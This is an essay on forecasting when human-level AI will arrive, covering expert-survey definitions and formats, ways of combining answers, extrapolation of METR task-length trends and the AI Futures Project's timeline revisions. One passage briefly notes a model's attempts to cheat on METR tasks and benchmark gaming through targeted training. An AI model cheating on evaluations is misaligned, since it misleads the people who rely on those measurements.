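Some distant forecasts can still be narrow. Poast (2023) observes in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that some very distant outcomes are easier to predict than those a few decades away. A forecaster doesn't need a wide range to say that Norway will probably not build nuclear weapons by 2050.

Totals that change slowly can also stay predictable for decades. In the energy forecasts that Kaack and her colleagues studied, errors for US electricity sales stayed within about 20%, while some for natural gas prices reached several hundred per cent. A precise 1980 forecast in Muehlhauser's collection put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Tripling the range on principle would not have improved that forecast.

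An interval can be too wide even when it contains the truth. The interval score penalises the extra width, which also makes the forecast less useful. A utility told that demand in 20 years will be between a tenth and ten times today's level will plan as it would have without a forecast.

Kahn and Wiener, despite their poor record, drew a useful distinction. They thought that large, aggregate trends were easier to project than unique events or special sequences of events. Together with the evidence on energy and nuclear weapons, this suggests a rule. Keep the width that the trend or past errors imply if all of these conditions hold:

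1. The quantity sums up many separate decisions, so that no single government or company can move it far.
2. The record is longer than the forecast horizon and includes at least one serious upheaval.
3. The outcome does not depend on a chain of steps that have yet to happen.
4. Two strangers would agree on whether the forecast had come true.

For each condition that fails, a forecaster can name the way the forecast could go wrong, give it a probability, and mix in a forecast for that case. The range should widen only as much as those probabilities imply. Electricity sales meet the conditions fairly well. The price of oil in 1980 failed the first condition, since a few governments could change it. A forecaster who had given even a 20% probability to a fight over market share would have included much lower prices in the range.

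If the range is too wide to guide a choice, the forecaster can split the question. For oil, that would mean one range if Saudi Arabia kept cutting its output, another if it stopped, and a probability for each case. Poast also argues that good forecasts in politics are conditional. He cites the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would become unstable again if the NATO alliance dissolved. Because NATO expanded instead, Poast considers the forecast quite accurate. It would be fairer to call it untested. Without a probability that NATO would dissolve, readers in 1990 also could not work out the overall chance of instability.

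## Defining human-level AI and asking experts for a date

Human-level AI has no standard definition, so part of the spread in published dates comes from people forecasting different events. The format of the question also affects the answers. In a large 2023 survey, two groups of AI researchers read the same definition of human-level AI. Those who answered in years typically gave it an even chance of arriving within 20 years, while those who answered in probabilities gave it an even chance within 40.

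### What counts as human-level

The *FAQ* from the research group AI Impacts describes its large survey of AI researchers, run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey has used two definitions of human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, respondents should ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They should also judge whether automation is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

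The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to forecast well, has used other definitions. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, explains that "advanced AI" in the tournament meant a single system that could do four things:

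- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it
- answer questions well across many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind that employers set in interviews
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play

FRI asks about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In a footnote, FRI describes this bar as "top human performance", which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

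Even a familiar label such as HLMI can change meaning. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines it as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task.

| Definition | What the AI must be able to do | Physical work | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task | Included | Cheaper than humans |
| FAOL (AI Impacts) | Every occupation | Included | Cheaper than humans |
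| HLMI (AI Futures Project) | Every cognitive task | Excluded | None |
| AGI (LEAP) | 90% of non-physical tasks in each desk job | Excluded | Five times human cost |
| Advanced AI (XPT) | Four tests | Excluded | None |

If AI could do all office work but robots still couldn't wire a house, neither of AI Impacts' definitions would be met, though the other three could be. The median date for HLMI was 2030 among forecasters in the AI Futures Project's 2025 exercise and 2047 among researchers in the 2023 survey. We can't tell how much of that gap comes from the definition, because different people answered at different times.

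The XPT offers a better comparison because overlapping groups of superforecasters answered several versions of the question. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly. They gave a 3.8% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as AI that makes world output grow by more than 15% in one year. The tournament's AI specialists expected advanced AI sooner, in 2046, with a 90% interval from 2029 to 2100, but there were only nine of them.

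These answers are compatible, since an AI could pass four tests without being able to replace every worker. Other answers were inconsistent. The superforecasters' median chance of 15% growth was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, although a later deadline can't make an event less likely. About 26% of them gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years. Unlike the tournament, the later survey didn't reward accuracy, so some people may have answered without much thought.

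### When a panel decides whether it has happened

Forecasters may disagree about whether an AI meets even a precise definition. LEAP therefore lets its own panel decide. Its AGI question is how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen. The XPT had a similar question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 21% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2100.

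A vote gives FRI a definite result for scoring forecasts, but it means forecasters must predict when the panel will accept that AGI exists, rather than when AGI arrives. AGI might exist for several years before most panelists accept it, or they might accept it too early. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2045 and expects the panel to take five more years to accept it should answer 2050. The panel will also have different members by the 2090s.

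An earlier LEAP question shows how easily this can cause confusion. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The first version of FRI's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability that it would be the closest match. But a predicted share of votes is not the probability that a scenario will be the closest match. As the essay *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* points out, someone who is 51% sure that 30% of panelists will choose a scenario should give the same answer as someone who is 99% sure of it.

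Suppose that forecasters answer with the share they expect on average. Three people with very different beliefs could then all answer 23%:

| Own probability of rapid progress | Expected vote for "rapid" if it happens | Expected vote for "rapid" if it doesn't | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 16% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

FRI corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Nobody can recover the experts' own probabilities from that figure. Some respondents may also have misread the question and given a probability instead. The AGI question is better because it asks for a probability, though it is still the probability of a vote's outcome.

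### Answers in years and answers in probabilities

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, whose 2,778 respondents had all recently published at one of six leading AI venues. For each milestone, half of the respondents gave the number of years until it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

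Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The right-hand column below leaves out the lowest 15% and the highest 15%.

| Question | Median answer | Middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 20 years | 7 to 50 years |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 50% | 10% to 95% |
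| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 70 years | 20 to 200 years |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 10% | 0% to 60% |

When experts answered in probabilities instead of years, the forecast time until a 50% chance of HLMI doubled from 20 to 40 years. Grace and colleagues combined the answers in a different way and also found a doubling, from 17 to 34 years. Earlier surveys had also produced later dates when people answered in probabilities.

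The effect on FAOL is harder to see because the two FAOL rows describe different points on the curve. People who answered in years typically put a 10% chance at 40 years and a 50% chance at 70. A straight line between those points gives about 23% at 50 years, compared with the other group's 10%. The format still matters, but by less than comparing "50% at 70 years" directly with "10% at 50 years" would suggest.

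Grace and colleagues don't know whether asking for years or asking for probabilities is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The experiments on interval estimates are some reason to prefer asking for probabilities, since people judged given ranges fairly realistically but produced ranges that were much too narrow. The HLMI answers fit that pattern. When asked for years, respondents gave a median of 50 years for a 90% chance of HLMI, but when asked for probabilities, they gave a median chance of only 50% at 40 years. However, most of the interval experiments used questions with known answers, and listing certain years could also influence people by suggesting which dates are reasonable.

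### Tasks and occupations

The difference between HLMI and FAOL is even larger. Grace and colleagues' combined curves reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL, and in the 2016 and 2022 surveys FAOL also came more than 60 years after HLMI. This is strange, because occupations seem to be made up of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, or be close to it.

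Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, but they suggest several possible causes:

- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before answering the FAOL question, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have led to later dates.
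- People may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks.
- Some people may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

The first two would be easy to test by changing the instructions or the order of the questions for a random half of the respondents. Until someone does that, neither date should be called the researchers' forecast. The earlier date, for HLMI, gets most of the attention. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for at least one of the definitions. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

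The researchers also seem to underestimate how much they disagree. When asked how far their view of the HLMI date differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot". Yet among people who answered in years, the middle 70% of answers for an even chance of HLMI ranged from 7 to 50 years.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

Each respondent gave only three points on a cumulative curve. To combine answers given in different formats, an analyst has to fill in the rest of each curve. Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail of late dates. It has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three.

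For example, the median FAOL answers were a 10% chance within 40 years, a 50% chance within 70 and a 90% chance within 100. A gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after about 112 years instead of 100. That error is small, but some were much larger. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a later date from 10% to 0.02%.

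Adamczewski traces the worst errors to how the analysis measured fit. It minimized the squared difference between the fitted and stated probabilities, so a miss of five percentage points counted the same at 50% as at 99%, even though near 99% it can leave out most of the remaining doubt. He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. This barely changed the combined forecast, since most of the original fits were acceptable. But anyone who wants a particular expert's 5th or 95th percentile should ask the expert for it, because the respondents never saw the curves fitted to their answers.

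### Averaging probabilities or taking the median

Once each expert has a curve, the analyst can combine the curves by taking the average or the median probability for each year. The table shows both methods for three invented experts.

| Chance by | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 60% | 10% | 0% | 23% | 10% |
| 2050 | 90% | 50% | 2% | 47% | 50% |
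| 2075 | 99% | 80% | 10% | 63% | 80% |
| 2100 | 100% | 90% | 30% | 73% | 90% |

The median follows expert B and gives an 80% interval from 2035 to 2100. The average gives a wider interval, starting before 2035 and ending after 2100, because expert A's probabilities raise it in the early years and expert C's lower it in the later years. Averaging the curves includes the disagreement between experts, since it is equivalent to picking one expert at random and then drawing a date from that person's curve.

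Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he plotted. The next table shows when the combined curves reach 20%, 50% and 80%. His 50% date for FAOL is slightly earlier than the published 2116.

| Question and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

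The average chance of FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because a substantial minority of researchers gave it little chance even over very long periods, not because researchers typically expect full automation to take eight centuries. In the last row, the central 60% of the forecast spans only 55 years, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone, even though the last row also includes the much later FAOL answers. The median therefore hides a lot of disagreement. It reaches 20% in 2048, but a quarter of the researchers gave a chance below 1% by that year and another quarter gave more than 60%.

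Whether to use the median or the average depends on what the curve is for. The median is a fair description of a typical respondent. The average is better for someone who wants a forecast and thinks any of the experts could be right, for the same reason that it is better to average the probabilities from several models. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it because it gives the same result whether we combine the experts' probabilities for each year or their years for each probability.

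Averaging the years themselves doesn't work, because a few people gave enormous numbers. Among people who answered in years, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the average was 1,310.

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. If one expert gives 1% and another 10%, their average is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to about 5%, while the geometric method falls to 1%. But many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single zero can make the combined probability zero. An analyst could replace these answers with less extreme values, but the result would depend heavily on which values they chose.

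### Why the 2023 dates are out of date

The 2023 survey is now more useful for studying how people answer such questions than for its dates. Researchers' expectations were already changing quickly when it was conducted. The 50% date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but it moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers took part, and their median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The 2023 survey's estimate was 27 years, or about 2050. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The people who gave the HLMI dates were therefore expecting much slower progress than occurred in at least one important field, though this doesn't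 show that their HLMI dates were wrong by as much.

### LEAP's dates for AGI

LEAP has surveyed its panel regularly since June 2025. The white paper describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. FRI chose experts whom policymakers might consult, but choosing prominent people doesn't remove selection effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

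Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, FRI asked the panel about AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. FRI's post summarises this as "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which is easy to read as an even chance by then. But the dates apply only if the vote happens, so we have to multiply each probability by 80%:

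| By | Chance if a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| The end of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall curve therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. A straight line between those points gives 2057 or 2058. The overall 80% interval extends past 2100, because the curve is still below 90% then. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 was about 40%.

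These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers. An expert who doubts that AGI will arrive this century probably also gives later dates for its arrival if it does. Averaging each expert's full curve would account for this and would probably give a wider range.

An overall median in the late 2050s is about ten years later than the 2023 survey's date for HLMI. That is surprising, because LEAP's definition is easier to meet in most respects. It excludes physical work, allows higher costs and doesn't require AI to do every task. The panel also answered more than two years later, after rapid progress. The need for a majority vote and the choice of experts may each explain part of the difference. We therefore can't treat dates from different surveys as if they measured the same thing.

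### Uncertainty and disagreement

A group's forecasts can be spread out because its members are unsure or because they disagree. When we average their probability distributions, the two sources add up exactly:

total variance = average variance of each person's forecast + variance of their central estimates

Murphy and colleagues estimated that, in the first three LEAP surveys, 49% of the variation came from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement among experts. These figures combine all the questions on which experts could express uncertainty, so the division for AGI dates could be different.

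If it were the same, someone who relied on a single expert would see only about half of the variance. The pooled standard deviation would be about 1.4 times that of a typical expert (1/√0.49). If all the distributions were bell curves, the 80% interval of an expert whose best guess matched the group's average would contain only 63% of the pooled probability.

Experts can disagree widely. In one LEAP survey, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Discussion doesn't always narrow their disagreement. During the XPT, the spread of superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, but the spread among the AI specialists grew by 35%.

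Pooling experts' forecasts partly makes up for individual ranges that are too narrow, because disagreement among the experts widens the combined range. Pooling can't correct a mistake they all share, such as the recent tendency of nearly every group to expect slower progress than occurred. A pooled range is therefore better than a typical expert's, but it may still be too narrow.

### How to ask for a date

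Most of these problems are avoidable. Someone asking experts for a date, or making their own forecast, can take the following steps:

1. Write down which tasks count, which humans the AI has to beat, what it may cost and whether physical work is included. Say whether the AI only has to be feasible or must be on sale or in wide use.
2. Ask first for the chance that the event will happen before some distant year, such as 2100. Then ask for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date if it does, and multiply through to get the overall curve.
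3. Ask for answers in both years and probabilities. In a large survey, different people can use each format. A single expert can use both, look at the two curves and decide how to reconcile them.
4. If a panel will decide whether the event has happened, ask separately for each person's own probability of the event and for the probability that the panel will say it has happened.
5. In a large survey, give half of the respondents concrete examples before the main question and the other half none, to find out how much the examples change the answers.
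6. Average the probabilities to get a combined forecast, and publish the individual answers with it.
7. Report at least two points on the curve. For the 2023 survey, Adamczewski suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103.

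## Turning a trend in AI performance into a range of dates

A forecaster can estimate when AI will reach human level by extrapolating from its past progress instead of asking experts for a date. The forecaster chooses a measure of performance, fits a trend to its growth, chooses the level that would count as human-level, and calculates when the trend reaches it. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but it is hard to choose the level and to judge whether growth will continue at the same pace.

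### The METR task length

The most widely used measure comes from METR. It is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR calls this a "time horizon", and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to find it:

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
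2. The AI attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the AI's chance of success for each human completion time.
4. The task length is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the answer was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That is how long the tasks take people, and AI usually finishes them several times faster. GPT-5's chance of success on a single task of about that length is often far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

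Later models soon became too capable for the test to measure well. The table's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), those for Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and those for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last column shows how many doublings separate the two ends of the confidence interval.

| Model | 50% task length | 95% confidence interval | Width in doublings |
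|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 |

The intervals are wide because only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

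### Calculating when the trend crosses a threshold

If the doubling time stays constant, the wait is

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current task length)

Suppose the best AI has a task length of three hours, a little more than GPT-5's. A threshold of one working month (167 hours) is 56 times as long, or 5.8 doublings away. A threshold of three working years (6,000 hours) is 11 doublings away. The table shows the wait for both thresholds, first from a starting task length of three hours and then from one of 40 hours, a working week.

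| Start and threshold | Doublings | Wait if doubling takes 4 months | Wait if doubling takes 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours to one working month | 5.8 | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 3 hours to three working years | 11.0 | 3.7 years | 7.3 years |
| 40 hours to one working month | 2.1 | 0.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 40 hours to three working years | 7.2 | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |

With a starting value of three hours, the crossing comes about 2 years later at the earliest and more than 7 years later at the latest. The newer starting value, with time counted from November 2026, gives a range from July 2027 to September 2031. Someone who used the old value today would add 3.7 doublings that have already happened. At four months per doubling, that would put the date 15 months too late.

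The choice of threshold matters as much as the trend. The two thresholds are 5.2 doublings apart, or 21 months at the faster pace, and there is no agreed way to choose between them. Even passing the higher threshold would show only that an AI can do long software tasks.

### What measurement errors do to the date

An error in the starting value moves the date by a fixed amount. If the true task length is half the measured length, the AI needs one more doubling, which takes four months at the faster pace. An error in the doubling time affects every remaining doubling, so it moves the date more when the threshold is farther away.

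*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how far errors in the human completion times could distort the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The task lengths were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to 1.2 doublings or about five months. If METR's stronger contractors did the harder tasks, the doubling time could also be wrong, but this possible bias remains untested.

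Increasing the length of tasks AI can complete by a given multiple may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend fitted over this easier range will overstate the pace of underlying progress.

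The doubling time depends heavily on the period and the task set. The first three estimates in the next table come from Ryan Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The other two come from January 2026, when METR (2026) replaced its original task set with a larger one.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Wait from 40 to 6,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 4.2 years |
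| 2024 only | 185 days | 3.7 years |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 2.7 years |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 2.2 years |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 1.8 years |

Changing the tasks alone shortened the wait by almost five months. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the old set covered the lengths that separated the best models in 2025, and many of those were in areas that AI companies deliberately train on. Scoring has also become harder. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat.

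More basically, the tasks may not resemble real work, because they are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. METR expects task lengths to differ between fields by several orders of magnitude, and has found that AI does much worse when people judge the work as a whole. The November update included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed new evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful.

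Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on research tasks inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. If that gap stayed constant, it would delay the forecast dates by just over five doublings, or 20 to 21 months at the faster pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If so, the benchmark's doubling time doesn't apply to real work, and adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast.

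### Why the late tail is long

The time AI takes to reach a threshold is the remaining distance divided by the speed of progress, so an even range of speeds gives a lopsided range of dates. Suppose a forecaster expects two doublings a year but thinks one or three are also possible. Going from 40 hours to three working years would take 3.6 years at two doublings a year. Three doublings a year would shorten that by 1.2 years, while one would lengthen it by 3.6. At half a doubling a year, it would take more than 14 years, and if progress stopped, AI would never reach the threshold.

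To get an interval forecast, the forecaster can give each input its own range and combine them. For example, take these 80% intervals, with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale for each input:

- a current task length of 20 to 80 hours
- a threshold of 167 to 6,000 hours
- a doubling time of 4 to 8 months

If the inputs are independent, the median crossing date is about the start of 2029, and the 80% interval runs from autumn 2027 to autumn 2030. Adding a one in four chance that the doubling time lengthens to two years, starting today, moves the median only to the middle of 2029 but moves the upper end of the interval to spring 2037.

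*METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, gave a specific reason to expect a slowdown. It put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributed the faster pace to a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of the computing budget. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as the estimate from November 2026, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

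Growth could also be faster than exponential. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the AI gets from 40 hours to three working years in 21 months instead of 29. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into the time before about March 2030, so the AI would pass every threshold by that date. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the one before, reaching three working years would take 40 months.

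*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives one argument for acceleration, based on how steeply an AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If that decline flattened out completely, the AI would be as reliable on long tasks as on short ones, and its task length would have no limit. The writer concedes that the trend is noisy. Past data can't settle whether progress will accelerate, because curves that have agreed closely so far can still diverge later. This caveat applies even though METR found that an exponential curve fitted results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

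### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has built a more elaborate version of this calculation. Its main milestone for programming is the automated coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is well short of human-level AI. AI that matches top experts at nearly every cognitive task is a later milestone in the model.

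The original model used METR's measurements to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder would need. It then projected the growth of effective compute, allowing for AI speeding up AI research, rather than extrapolating task length directly over time. It repeated this for many simulated futures, each with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the spread of arrival dates became the forecast.

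In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates for the automated coder earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave four main reasons:

- They switched to METR's new task set.
- They added results for newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
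- Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, lowered the task length that an automated coder would need at an 80% success rate from three years to one.

By the simple formula, the last two changes could move the date from late 2029 to spring 2028. Late 2029 was about 46 months away when the year began, or 8.4 doublings at 5.5 months each. At four months each, those doublings take about 33 months. Lowering the threshold to a third of its earlier value removes 1.6 doublings, or another 6 months, which leaves 27. The new doubling time and the new threshold, which was a judgment rather than a measurement, are therefore enough to explain almost the whole revision.

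*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two inputs to task length, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers and the revenue of the leading AI company, because by August its forecasters saw two serious weaknesses in relying on task length. They did not know what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does, and people disagreed strongly about whether growth in task length would accelerate.

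A simplified version of the speed-up method subtracts one from the speed-up factor, so that zero means no help, and assumes that the result grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up factor of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a factor of 20 for an automated coder. The result therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder.

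But the evidence for the starting value was weak. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Starting from 4 would bring the date forward to autumn 2027, and 1.04 would push it back to spring 2030. The threshold is easier to defend than the one for task length, but the current value is harder to measure.

The authors then weighted the three methods and adjusted the results by judgment. Their August forecasts for the automated coder assumed that progress would go as fast as was technically feasible:

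| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three used the same model and largely the same evidence. The early ends of their ranges are within five months of each other, but the late ends are 40 years apart. The data put some limit on how soon the automated coder could arrive, but hardly any on how late.

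The next revision came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, largely because of AI. The forecast now focused on when AI would become a superhuman researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

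Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The full model gave a median of February 2027 across the simulated futures that matched November's speed-up of 1.7. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because the speed-up had to grow more slowly than it did in most of those futures. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecast could easily move again because it depends so heavily on this one uncertain estimate.

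### Whether a revision was too large

New evidence should change a forecast, but the forecaster's earlier interval limits how large the changes should usually be. If someone gives an event probability p, the chance that they will ever raise it to a higher probability q should be at most p/q. Otherwise, their average future probability would be above p, and they should have given a higher probability. Someone who says 10% today should see at most a 20% chance of ever saying 50%.

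This gives a way to check Kokotajlo's revisions. In March 2026, Forethought reported his distribution for the arrival of AI that matches top experts, which had a median of 2030 and a 28% chance of arrival by January 2029. His April update moved the median about a year and a half earlier, to roughly January 2029, so his probability of arrival by then rose from 28% to about 50%. For a consistent forecaster, the chance of such a rise can be as high as 56%, so the April revision doesn't suggest that the March range was too narrow.

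The November revision was larger. The March distribution implied a 10–27% chance that this kind of AI would arrive before 2028, and the team's new figure was 35–65%. If Kokotajlo's probability rose from 15% to 50%, the chance of such a rise was at most 30%. Part of the rise may come from the new forecast's assumption that nobody slows development. The revision is at most mild evidence against the March distribution, and much weaker evidence than the model's failure to predict the November speed-up.

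A longer record allows a stricter test. If the forecasts are bell curves, the variance of a forecast should equal the average variance that remains after new evidence plus the variance of the changes in its median. The new median should therefore fall outside the old 80% interval only 7% of the time if a year's evidence removes half of the variance, and 1% of the time if it removes a quarter. A forecaster whose medians fall outside their old intervals more often than this is giving ranges that are too narrow, and this can be checked before any of the forecast events has happened.

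The direction of revisions should be unpredictable, because a forecaster who expects to move their date earlier next quarter should move it now. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier in April, August and November, but before 2026 it had moved later, so there is no consistent drift.

New evidence should also narrow the range on average, though not every time. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that its range for the automated coder could widen if its forecast date moved later. The remaining probability would spread over more years, and computing power and research staff would grow more slowly in those later years.

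### What a model's range leaves out

The simulated futures differ in their inputs but all follow the same equations. Their spread shows how uncertain the dates would be if the equations were right and only the inputs were uncertain. Running more simulations makes the percentiles more precise but doesn't test the equations.

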